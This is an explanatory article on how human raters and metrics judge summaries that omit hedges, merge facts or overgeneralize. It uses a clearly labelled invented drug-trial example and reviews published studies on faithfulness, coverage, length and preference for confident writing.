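# How human raters judge fluent summaries that omit, merge or generalize source details

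## What can a readable summary leave out or alter, and how do people rate it?

In automatic summarization, a computer program turns a long text into a short one. An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from the source. An abstractive summary puts the source's content into new wording, as language models usually do when asked for a summary. Developers pay people to rate such summaries so that they can compare and train systems. Raters can tell within seconds whether a summary reads well, but they have to go back to the source to find out whether it kept what mattered.

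An invented passage about a drug trial is enough to show what can go missing:

> At eleven clinics, researchers gave 240 adults over 65 with chronic migraine either 20 mg of corvadine a day or a placebo. Those on corvadine had two fewer headache days a month than those on placebo, though the difference may be due to chance. In a separate study of people with kidney disease, one in ten of those who took corvadine developed an irregular heartbeat.

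Below are a careful summary of it and three that go down a little more smoothly.

| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| Careful | Adults over 65 with chronic migraine who took 20 mg of corvadine a day had two fewer headache days a month than those on placebo, though this may be due to chance. In a separate study, one in ten people with kidney disease developed an irregular heartbeat on the drug. |
| Unhedged | Adults over 65 with chronic migraine who took 20 mg of corvadine a day had two fewer headache days a month than those on placebo. In a separate study, one in ten people with kidney disease developed an irregular heartbeat on the drug. |
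| Merged | Adults over 65 with chronic migraine who took 20 mg of corvadine a day had two fewer headache days a month than those on placebo, though this may be due to chance, and one in ten developed an irregular heartbeat. |
| Generalized | Patients who take 20 mg of corvadine a day have two fewer headache days a month than those on placebo, though this may be due to chance. In a separate study, one in ten people with kidney disease developed an irregular heartbeat on the drug. |

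The unhedged summary lacks a qualification, meaning wording that limits a claim: a hedge (as here), a condition, a population or a time.

The merged summary is an example of merging, or sentence fusion, which combines content from two or more source sentences into one. Merging is harmless in itself. The careful summary also does it, taking the patients and the dose from one source sentence and the result from the next, but those facts belong together. The merged summary is wrong because it combines facts about different people, since the irregular heartbeat occurred in other people.

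The generalized summary contains an overgeneralization, a claim broader than the source's. It applies a finding about older adults with chronic migraine to patients in general, partly by changing the tense. "Patients who took the drug had fewer headache days" would still be true of this trial, but "Patients who take the drug have fewer" extends the claim to everyone who takes it.

There are three separate questions: whether real summaries omit, merge or generalize source details, whether raters notice, and whether they mind when they do notice. Evidence that answers one of these questions seldom answers another.

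### When an omission is a fault

All four summaries leave out the eleven clinics and the 240 patients. An omission is any source content absent from the summary, and a text without omissions would be a copy. Even in medicine, Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008) acknowledge that an abstract, the short summary at the head of a trial report, can hold only limited information. They do so in their guidance, *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*. An omission is a fault if someone who reads only the summary would conclude or do something that the source does not support.

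Leaving out the eleven clinics is acceptable, since no doctor would prescribe differently for knowing the number. Leaving out the hedge is a fault, because a doctor who read only the summary would think the benefit had been shown, when the source leaves open that there is none. Cutting the last sentence would also be a fault, because the doctor might then give corvadine to a migraine patient with kidney disease. The omission of the 240 patients is harder to judge. A statistician would want the figure, and Hopewell and colleagues count the number of participants among their essential items, but most readers would already get the warning from the hedge. Whether an omission is a fault therefore depends partly on who is reading, and two careful raters can disagree about the same one.

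Researchers have used versions of this test in different settings. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI study of Reddit post summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to a reader who can't see the original. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, on instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts missing information as an omission only when safe and effective care requires it.

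Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, turned the idea into a procedure for news previews, the headline and image that people see on social media. A language model generates one interpretation from the preview alone and another from the full article, then compares them. The preview counts as misleading if the two interpretations differ substantially on the nature or implications of the event. Human annotators agreed with the resulting labels more than 94% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues had kept only previews that two different models labeled the same way, which excluded many of the borderline cases.

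Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that readers often judge a clinical trial by its abstract and that some health professionals have no access to the full report. The 2008 guidance had already warned that an abstract that omitted important side effects could seriously mislead.

### Two measures of what a summary keeps

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the content of a summary. Coverage is the share of the source's important content that the summary conveys. Both become fractions once someone has split the texts into small pieces:

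faithfulness = claims in the summary that the source supports ÷ all claims in the summary

coverage = important source units that the summary conveys ÷ all important source units

The source can be divided into content units, which are single small facts that an annotator can mark as present in or absent from another text. The corvadine passage has perhaps five that matter: the benefit concerns adults over 65 with chronic migraine; the dose was 20 mg a day; patients on the drug had two fewer headache days a month than patients on placebo; the difference may be due to chance; and, in a separate study, one in ten people with kidney disease developed an irregular heartbeat. The summaries can be divided into claims in the same way.

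| Summary | Claims supported | Faithfulness | Units conveyed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Unhedged | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Merged | 4 of 5 | 80% | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Generalized | 4 of 5 | 80% | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The unhedged summary ties with the careful one on faithfulness, although it lacks words that could affect a prescription. The reason, according to Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, is that an omitted fact leaves no text in the summary to check. In one of their examples, the reference summary states that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and the altered version states that "a large share" were. That is still true, so someone checking the summary line by line will find no error.

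Simply omitting a detail leaves the remaining statements true, whereas merging or generalizing details can produce a new, false statement. In the merged summary, for example, one in ten older migraine patients has an irregular heartbeat, which nobody observed. The distinction is less clear than the table suggests, though, because an omission can also change the meaning of the remaining words. If the unhedged summary had read "corvadine cuts headache days by two a month", the missing hedge would have turned a reported difference into an unsupported claim of cause, and faithfulness would have dropped to three claims in four.

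A summary that copies its source word for word can still combine details falsely. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, show an extractive summary of a news story about Mount Everest in which the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" is followed directly by "to clean up the trash". The climbers had died trying to reach the top, and the clean-up was a different expedition.

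Scores depend on the size of the units being counted. Song, Su and colleagues (2024) use essentially the same two fractions in *FineSurE*, an automatic evaluation method built on language models, but they count whole sentences for faithfulness. In their worked example, one of three summary sentences is correct and three of four key facts are included, giving scores of 33% and 75%. If annotators score the corvadine summaries by sentence, the merged summary's faithfulness score falls from 80% to zero because its only sentence contains an error. The generalized summary's score falls to 50%, and the unhedged one's stays at 100%.

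A harder problem with coverage is that somebody must decide what counts as important. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) define their score much as above, as covered facts divided by covered plus missing facts. They concede that it is practically impossible to draw up a definitive list of required facts, so they use the relevant facts in a fixed set of texts instead.

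Medicine comes closer to an agreed list than most fields. Hopewell and colleagues polled journal editors, clinicians and methodologists over three rounds on 27 candidate items and settled the final checklist at a meeting. The checklist includes who took part, the dose, the main result with its precision, and harms. Because it also includes how many people the researchers randomized, a strict user would add the 240 patients as a sixth unit and lower the careful summary's score to 83%.

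*Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* describes an experiment that applied that checklist to abstracts of real trials. Judges found abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT more readable than the originals, but the GPT abstracts met far fewer of the checklist's items. *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?* gives the item-by-item figures for 62 trials. For example, 76% of the original abstracts stated who was eligible to take part, compared with 55% of those by GPT-3.5 and 18% of those by GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old.

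Both fractions count every piece equally, so omitting the hedge lowers the unhedged summary's score exactly as much as omitting the dose would have. The two percentages can therefore show where a summary lost something, but deciding whether the loss is a fault still requires the question about the reader.

### How people rate summaries

Researchers rarely have people rate long summaries piece by piece. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers, published between 2018 and 2022, on summaries of 150 words or more. Of these, 101 included no human evaluation, 24 had people rate whole summaries on a scale, 13 had people compare summaries side by side, and only six had people judge smaller parts of a summary.

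A side-by-side comparison yields a pairwise preference: the rater sees two summaries and picks the better one. The labelers whom Stiennon and colleagues hired also marked, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were in the choice. The project gathered more than 64,000 such comparisons and used them to train a reward model, a model that predicts which output raters prefer and whose score then guides the training of the summarizer. For a post *x*, a preferred summary *y*₁ and a rejected summary *y*₂, the reward model's loss is

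−log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂) )

where *r* is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score pulls ahead. The rater's reasons appear nowhere in the formula. Someone who chose the unhedged summary without noticing the missing hedge, and someone who noticed and did not care, supply the same data.

Preference training means training a model on comparisons, either through a reward model or directly. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the model maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

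A single score rates one summary on its own, typically out of five, seven or a hundred. When it covers overall quality, it is an overall preference, like a pairwise choice, because it gives one judgement with no separate record of the reasons. A rater who gives the merged summary five out of seven may have taken off two points for the misplaced side effect or for an overlong sentence.

Stiennon and colleagues split that judgement up by having labelers score some summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Their rubric caps accuracy at 5 for any summary that contradicts the source or adds to it, so the merged summary could get at most 5. It would probably get 4, the score for a substantial error. The unhedged summary would lose points on coverage, where 4 means that at least one important piece is missing. It might also lose points on accuracy, because a summary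 with misleading implications can't get a 7. A labeler could reasonably count the lost hedge under either heading, or both.

Claim-by-claim checking replaces the rating scale with yes-or-no decisions. Krishna and colleagues split summaries at conjunctions and punctuation, because whole sentences contained too much information, and asked annotators whether the source states, heavily implies or logically entails each piece. A summary's score is the share of its pieces that pass. On 120 summaries with three annotators each, these scores varied less between annotators than ratings of whole summaries did, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 points out of 100, compared with 14.0.

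This kind of check starts from the summary, so it cannot find omissions. Measuring coverage requires starting from the source. In *UniSumEval*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), language models proposed key facts from each source. Annotators confirmed 2,509 of the 2,673 as correct, relevant and significant, then matched each confirmed fact to the summary sentences that convey it. Agreement on the matching averaged 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it fell to 0.41 for medical literature. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out that this kind of matching does not assess faithfulness, so a high coverage score is no evidence that a summary is faithful.

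Finally, people may judge a summary without the source. They can tell whether it is clear, but all four corvadine summaries are clear, and nothing in the merged one shows that the heartbeat problem arose in other patients. Source access means that the annotator has the original document while judging. It makes such errors detectable in principle, but the annotator may not read the document closely.

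Stiennon and colleagues used both conditions in sequence. Before comparing two summaries, their labelers wrote down what they thought each one meant without having seen the post, because readers who already know the story tend to miss ambiguities. A labeler who had written "corvadine prevents headaches" for the unhedged summary and then read the source could easily see that the hedge was missing.

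## Do raters prefer the smoother summary?

In early studies comparing large language models with older summarizers, people usually preferred the language model's summary, even where it gave fewer specifics. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had 120 crowd workers judge summaries of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. For each article, workers picked the best and worst of three summaries: one from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model given a one-line instruction, and one each from BRIO and T0, both trained on standard collections of news summaries. The researchers left "best" undefined and told workers to go by what they would like to see while browsing the web. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, at least 20 percentage points ahead of the runner-up. All three workers assigned to an article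 agreed on the best summary less than 30% of the time.

For one of the CNN stories, about mortgages, BRIO's summary gives the average rate on a 30-year loan, 5.09%, and the week it applied to. GPT-3's summary omits both details but says that rates have fallen slightly and are still well above last year's. It also mentions that the Federal Reserve has been raising interest rates and is likely to do so again, which BRIO's summary leaves out. Goyal and colleagues found that, across the CNN articles, GPT-3 likewise gave fewer names, dates and figures (10.5 per 100 words, against BRIO's 12.9) but covered more of the story.

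A worker who picked GPT-3 may therefore have liked the prose or the wider coverage. Workers' written reasons suggest that content mattered to them, at least when they noticed an omission or error. They most often faulted T0's CNN summaries for being short and for including irrelevant details while missing key points. When they ranked BRIO last on a BBC article, the main reason was misleading or incorrect information.

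Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, compared human-written summaries with those by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In five tasks, ranging from news to computer code, two graduate students per task compared summaries in pairs with the source in front of them. They preferred the GPT summaries in every task. But the human summaries were the reference summaries supplied with the datasets, and many were poor. Annotators who looked for statements that the source contradicted or did not contain found 62 in the human summaries of multi-article news and five in GPT-4's. For code, they found 46 and nine. In these two tasks, the raters may have preferred GPT-4's summaries simply because they were more accurate.

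*Element-aware Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) supports that explanation. Its annotators scored GPT-3's summaries above almost all the datasets' original references, but below the study's own references.

### Four ways of rating the same summaries

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what such preferences measure. They built RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 human judgements of summaries. For part of it, crowd workers judged the same summaries in four ways. This part covered 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a dataset that uses the bullet points published with news articles as reference summaries. The summaries came from twelve systems, nearly all trained on data of this kind.

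| What the worker judged from | What the worker decided |
|---|---|
| The summary alone | How good it seems, imagining that it summarizes a longer news article (1 to 5) |
| The summary and the article | How well it captures the key points, all of them and only them (1 to 5) |
| The summary and the reference summary | How similar the information in the two is, whatever the wording (1 to 5) |
| The summary and content units taken from the reference | Whether each unit is present (yes or no) |

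The last method produces a coverage score in which the reference summary stands in for the source:

*f* = matched units ÷ all units

A longer summary has more room for matches, so the researchers also calculated a version that penalizes length:

normalized score = *f* × e^min(0, (1 − *L*) ÷ α)

Here *L* is the summary's length divided by the reference's, and α sets how heavy the penalty is. A summary no longer than the reference keeps its whole score. With α = 2, the value used for these articles, a summary 40% longer than the reference keeps about 82% of its score.

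Liu, Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each system's scores and compared the methods. Workers' ratings with the article correlated at 0.926 with their ratings without it, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The ratings with the article correlated at −0.093 with the normalized unit scores. Workers who had the article were asked about key points, which nobody can check without it, yet their ratings ranked the systems almost exactly as a general impression of the text did.

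With only 12 systems, a correlation of averages can make the underlying judgements look more consistent than they are. For individual summaries, the correlation falls from 0.926 to 0.526. Four workers had each rated about 20 articles. After reading an article, they scored how well the summary covered its key points. These scores correlated more strongly with their own earlier or later impressions of the summaries alone (0.404) than with other workers' key-point scores (0.188). Overall agreement on the key-point question was only 0.22, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.75 for marking content units.

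### Longer or fuller?

Length explains part of this. Systems with longer summaries got higher ratings, both when workers saw the article (a correlation of 0.875 between length and rating) and when they didn't (0.833). Controlling for length with a partial correlation lowers the 0.926 to about 0.74, though this is a rough figure because it is based on 12 systems.

Raters who favour longer summaries may want the extra detail, or they may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The −0.093 seems to support the second explanation because it suggests that the ratings were unrelated to how many of the reference's facts a summary contained, but the normalization biases that comparison. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues chose α so that the normalized score would not depend on length, which also removes credit for any facts that the extra length added.

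Their results for the 12 systems also include raw scores, which correlate with average length at about 0.76. GSum, the wordiest system at 78 words, matched 44% of the units, while GLOBAL, the tersest at 56 words, matched 36%. If ratings and raw scores both rose this strongly with length, they must also have correlated with each other, at roughly 0.35 or higher, unless the 100 rated articles were unusual. So raters who gave long summaries high marks were, to some extent, rewarding coverage, whether or not they checked it.

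Length also confounds the earlier preference for GPT-3. On CNN articles, its summaries averaged about 68 words, BRIO's 58 and T0's 40, and workers preferred them in that order. Fonseca and Cohen (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, reduced this problem by instructing models to write summaries of scientific papers about as long as the human ones. Evaluators saw one human and two model summaries of each of 30 papers, and the model summaries received 83% of the votes for best. Random voting would have given them 67%, since they made up two-thirds of the candidates. Evaluators therefore still preferred the model summaries with length roughly matched, but by less than the 83% suggests.

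Raters can also find one summary more detailed and still prefer another. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) hired professional proofreaders to rank summaries by three models. On CNN/DailyMail articles, the proofreaders preferred the summary by StableLM, an open model, to GPT-4's only 21% of the time, but they chose StableLM's 76% of the time when asked which best captured the main details of the event. They ranked the summaries before seeing the article, so they were judging how detailed each summary looked and could not tell which details were the main ones.

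### Why GPT-3 scored both highest and lowest

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not among the 12 systems, with three other models in a separate evaluation. They also had workers rate the reference summaries.

| Source of summary | Average words | Units matched | Similarity to reference | Rating with article | Rating without article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.5 | 0.268 | 2.74 | 3.76 | 3.72 |
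| BART | 69.5 | 0.367 | 2.93 | 3.52 | 3.58 |
| BRIO | 66.4 | 0.429 | 3.07 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| T0 | 61.6 | 0.295 | 2.84 | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| Reference | 54.9 | – | – | 2.94 | 2.85 |

Workers rated GPT-3's summaries highest whether or not they saw the article, even though those summaries matched the fewest units. BART's summaries were just as long but matched more units and got lower ratings, so length cannot be the reason.

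GPT-3's lead over BART grew from 0.14 points to 0.24 once workers had the article and could look for missing facts. If smooth prose had been hiding what GPT-3 left out, we would expect the lead to shrink. Either workers did not look for omissions, or they looked and thought that GPT-3 had covered the story well.

One of the examples, a report on a football match between Chelsea and Arsenal, makes the second possibility easier to believe. BRIO's summary matched seven of the nine content units from the reference summary, and GPT-3's matched three. GPT-3's summary left out, among other things, that the injured player, Oscar, was Brazilian and that he went off at half-time. It did include that television pundits thought the goalkeeper's collision with Oscar deserved a penalty, and that some thought it deserved a red card, which none of the nine units mentions. Workers who had the article gave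 GPT-3's summary 4.00 and BRIO's 3.33, a preference that a football fan might well share.

In the same pair, GPT-3's summary omits a more important kind of detail. BRIO's summary attributes the "possible concussion" to the manager, José Mourinho, while GPT-3's doesn't attribute it to anyone. The content units could not capture this omission because the reference summary doesn't mention a concussion.

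GPT-3's score of 0.268 thus shows that its summaries covered a different selection of facts from the bullet points. Unit matching cannot test whether the summaries were faithful, and the score is evidence that they left out important facts only if the bullet points are a good guide to importance. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge the doubt about the quality of the references, which their own raters put last. The study establishes only that people who can see the source can give coverage scores that closely follow how much they like the text.

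### Human summaries ahead in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), had a different outcome. It tested five leading models of spring 2026 (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) against human-written summaries. The sources were mostly much harder than news stories: Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, sets of news articles on one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

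For each of 1,820 sources, three annotators saw the source and six unlabeled summaries, one written by a human and five by models. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Informativeness is close to what the previous section called coverage, and a summary could get the top score only if it omitted nothing "that would change the reader's understanding". Faithfulness concerned whether the claims were accurate, coherence whether the text was well organized and easy to read, and conciseness whether it avoided repetition and padding. Annotators ranked all six summaries by overall quality only after they had finished these scores.

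Annotators rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points above every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but they rated GPT's and Claude's 0.13 to 0.25 points above the human ones on coherence. This would make sense if models write more smoothly and people keep more of what matters. Annotators still ranked the human summaries higher overall, in 66% to 90% of comparisons with each model.

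They did so even though the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. Raters favoured length in RoSE, but they do not always do so.

The result does not prove that annotators valued content above style. On the scientific papers, for instance, a subset of 24 gave the human summaries an average lead of 0.34 points on informativeness and 0.37 on faithfulness, and a deficit of 0.11 on coherence and 0.09 on conciseness. An annotator who weighted all four qualities equally would still prefer the human summary, by a net 0.51 points. The same sum is positive for all five kinds of source, because the models' advantage in readability was too small to make up the difference. Estimating how much weight annotators gave each quality requires a regression, which the next section covers.

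Part of the human summaries' lead also depends on how faithfulness is defined. Annotators could count a claim as faithful if it was well-known background that the source took for granted, but a strict definition requires support from the source. People who explain science to the public often add such background. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues automatically checked summaries against the source alone, the human summaries of scientific papers scored 0.689, below those of all five models (0.724 to 0.752). The human summaries still scored higher on the other four kinds of source.

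#### Did the way of asking decide the winner?

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured the models because raters who give one overall judgement cannot easily separate fluency from information, so they credit the smoother text with content it lacks. Scoring fluency and information separately shows the trade-off between them.

Their own ranking is hard to reconcile with the simple claim that overall judgements generally favour fluent text. The ranking was also a single overall judgement, and the human summaries won it comfortably. If the claim were true, the models that led on coherence should have done better in the ranking than on the content scores.

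A modified form of the explanation could still be true. Annotators scored each summary for missing key points and wrong claims before they ranked the summaries. Scoring may have given them reasons to mark down a smooth summary that they would have ranked first on a quick reading. The study's design makes it impossible to tell whether it did, because every annotator followed the same order. Researchers could test this by having half the annotators rank first and score afterwards. If the models did much better in that half, scoring first would have changed the ranking, and the early studies' results would seem to be due to their format.

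The annotators are another possible cause. To qualify, candidates had to score 20 trial sources much as experts with doctorates had, and only 167 of 787 passed. The researchers reminded annotators of the standards when agreement slipped and excluded those who kept diverging from the rest. Agreement on the final scores was 0.70 or higher on every dimension, far above the 0.22 for RoSE's key-point question. These annotators were selected and supervised to apply a rubric carefully. Crowd workers told to pick whatever they would like to read online may behave quite differently, and developers often collect that kind of judgement.

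The comparison also depends on the quality of the human summaries. Pu and colleagues had compared models with references full of unsupported statements. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked their references by having 81 people write 120 new summaries, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. The models fell further behind these summaries than the original references on informativeness and faithfulness, for every kind of source. The researchers mainly wanted to rule out the possibility that the models had seen the published references in training, but the result also shows that careful human summaries are harder to match than those in the average dataset.

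The sources were also harder to summarize. On scientific papers, human-written summaries led in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third. Much of the early work used single news stories, which have less detail for a model to omit.

Of these explanations, poor references have the most direct support. Two studies replaced or supplemented the references, and in both, the human-written summaries then fared better. The effect of scoring first is plausible but untested.

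#### Model judges gave the same verdict

The figures for short and long papers came from language models acting as judges. The five models scored all the summaries under the same instructions as the human annotators, and the researchers excluded each model's scores for its own summaries. The human-written summaries did slightly better with these judges than with people, winning 70% to 95% of comparisons. On individual dimensions, the judges agreed with the human majority about which summary was better 72% to 84% of the time.

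Including the models' ratings of their own summaries made little difference to which summaries scored higher on content, but it reversed some close results on style. On coherence, for example, GPT's summaries went from 0.02 points behind the human ones to 0.13 points ahead. So the models' bias toward their own writing is clearest in their ratings of style.

The model judges cannot help with the question about order, because their instructions also put the four scores before the ranking.

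### Holding the prose fixed

All these comparisons are between whole summaries by different writers, which differ in several ways at once. GPT-3's summaries differed from BRIO's in sentence length, vocabulary and choice of facts, and the human summaries of 2026 had a more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more information than the models'. The raters' preferences therefore don't show how they would have reacted to a single missing qualification in otherwise identical prose.

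The careful and unhedged corvadine summaries would make a suitable pair, since they differ only in the words "though this may be due to chance". Researchers could ask one group to choose between them with the source and another without it. They could then point out the missing hedge and let everyone choose again. People who switched to the careful version would probably have overlooked the loss, while those who stuck with the unhedged one would have noticed it and not minded. A second pair, in which the shorter version lacks seven unimportant words, would show how many people simply prefer shorter sentences.

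## How much do errors weigh in an overall preference?

An overall score comes without reasons, but researchers can estimate them afterwards if they also have a list of each text's faults. If texts with a certain fault score lower than similar texts without it, the average drop is the fault's weight. A regression estimates all the weights at once:

score = baseline − *w*₁*e*₁ − *w*₂*e*₂ − …

Each *e* is 1 if the text has that fault and 0 if it doesn't, and each *w* is the number of points the fault takes off the score.

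Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, fitted a model of this kind to 900 texts, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers checked every text for ten kinds of error. The two that matter most for summaries are factual errors, which are false whatever the prompt said, and inconsistency, which means misrepresenting or changing information in the prompt. When the prompt contains the article to summarize, inconsistency is much the same as unfaithfulness. A second group, who never saw the list of errors, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

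The researchers used Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights. In its usual form, it looks for the weights that minimize

½ × average squared prediction error + α × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*₁₀|)

With α set to 0.01, the penalty reduces small weights to exactly zero, so only errors that clearly help to predict the score keep a weight. Six of the ten errors kept one. Refusing to answer had by far the most influence, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered scores much less.

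The four errors with zero weight, such as harmful content and bad grammar, were also the rarest. Lasso shrinks the weights of rare errors more, by roughly α ÷ *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of texts with the error and α is the penalty strength. An error found in 1% of texts must therefore lower the score by about one point before it gets any weight. The reduction is about 0.2 points for factual errors, which checkers found in about 6% of texts, and about 0.5 points for refusals, found in about 2%. The real gap between refusals and factual errors is therefore probably wider than the estimate.

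This ranking is weak evidence of how people choose between two summaries. Only one of the three tasks was summarization (the others were product descriptions and how-to guides), and the weights combine all three. Refusals predictably score low because they give the reader nothing, but a rater comparing two summaries of an article will seldom see one. The list of errors also has no category for omissions, so the unhedged corvadine summary would probably pass all ten checks, unless a checker decided that dropping the hedge had changed the information.

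The checkers who marked errors agreed well about refusals (0.94) but less about factual errors (0.64). If they mark some sound texts as wrong and some wrong texts as sound, the two groups become more alike, and the estimated weight of errors shrinks.

A general bad impression could push the weight the other way. Hosking and colleagues planted texts a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But checkers also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the prompt. The checkers seem to have decided a text was bad and then found more wrong with it.

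### Does checking for errors change the score?

The checkers also gave an overall score, after looking for errors. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the other group's did, partly because a person's score will naturally fit the errors they marked themselves better than those marked by someone else.

Average scores avoid this problem. Raters who hadn't checked for errors scored the model Falcon 40B higher than MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had checked scored MPT higher, by 3.77 to 3.66. They had marked 8% of Falcon's texts as inconsistent, compared with 3% of MPT's, so Falcon may well have lost its lead because raters looked for errors, although differences this small could be chance.

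Scoring first may also have helped the human summaries in the 2026 comparison, but it doesn't always help human writing. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the human-written texts came third of five among raters who hadn't checked for errors and last among those who had. The raters who checked had marked more factual errors in the human-written texts than in any model's.

### Confident writing hides errors

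In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave five models the same kinds of prompts with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure of the topic or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers judged the overall quality, errors and style of 1,500 of the resulting texts. Because a change of style might also change how many errors a text actually contains, the researchers checked 300 texts themselves.

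| Style requested | Inconsistent, according to crowdworkers | Inconsistent, according to the authors | Factually wrong, according to crowdworkers | Factually wrong, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. As the writing became more assertive, the authors found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers reported inconsistency more than half as often as the authors did in cautious texts, but less than a seventh as often in assertive ones.

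The authors checked only about 60 texts in each style and knew what they were testing, so their figures are rough. The apparent rise in real errors could be chance, but the crowdworkers' figures come from many more texts and fell by about two-thirds. Cautious texts also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, so crowdworkers should have found fewer errors in them.

Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported about a quarter as many inconsistent texts as the authors did, whether the language was simple or complex.

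Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. People may prefer confident writing, or they may rate an answer as more assertive because it is well written. Assertive instructions raised quality scores slightly, and cautious ones produced the lowest scores, which suggests tone has some effect. But the cautious instruction also led to refusals and shorter answers, so tone can't account for the whole difference.

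Hosking and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human preferences with reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models differ in other ways.

Removing a hedge makes a summary more assertive, so the unhedged corvadine summary might get a better score than the careful one, and any other errors in it might be harder to spot. The experiment doesn't establish this, because its cautious texts made the writer sound ignorant, whereas "this may be due to chance" describes a limit of the research. A rater could value that kind of caution even if they dislike writers who sound ignorant.

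### Which features do preferred summaries have?

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied only summaries, using 5,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries chosen at random from the data OpenAI released with Stiennon and colleagues' study. They described each summary by a set of factors. GPT-4 judged whether the summary was fluent and clear, whether it matched the post's purpose and style, how many of its facts the post did not support, and how many were off the post's main focus. The researchers used simple counts to measure the summary's length, the share of the post's wording it reused, and its share of new words.

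To rank the factors, Hu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which can also rank players in a league. Each factor *i* has a strength *p*ᵢ, and it beats factor *j* with probability *p*ᵢ ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The strengths start from a guess, and the following update improves them:

new *p*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ ÷ Σⱼ [ (*w*ᵢⱼ + *w*ⱼᵢ) ÷ (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ) ]

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of times *i* beat *j*, *W*ᵢ is the total wins for *i*, and the sum is over all other factors. After each round, the strengths are rescaled to add up to 1.

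Suppose there are only two factors, "no unsupported facts" and "many unsupported facts". They are compared 40 times, and the first wins 30. Both start with a strength of 0.5. The update gives the first 30 ÷ (40 ÷ 1) = 0.75 and the second 10 ÷ (40 ÷ 1) = 0.25. These already add up to 1, and another round leaves them unchanged. With two factors, the strengths equal the win rates, but with dozens they also depend on which factors each one is compared with, because a win over a strong factor counts for more than a win over a weak one.

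These are some of the strongest and weakest factors in the Reddit comparisons:

| Factor | Strength |
|---|---|
| Same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Clear | 0.0591 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| Reuses much of the post's wording | 0.0395 |
| No unsupported facts | 0.0377 |
| Two unsupported facts | 0.0142 |
| Among the shortest quarter | 0.0139 |
| Many off-focus facts | 0.0100 |
| Many unsupported facts | 0.0067 |

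The strengths suggest that labelers minded a single unsupported fact a little. The factor "one unsupported fact" is in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten, so its strength must lie between 0.0316, the tenth-strongest score, and 0.0171, the tenth-weakest. The model therefore implies that "no unsupported facts" would beat "one unsupported fact" between 54% and 69% of the time, and "many unsupported facts" 85% of the time.

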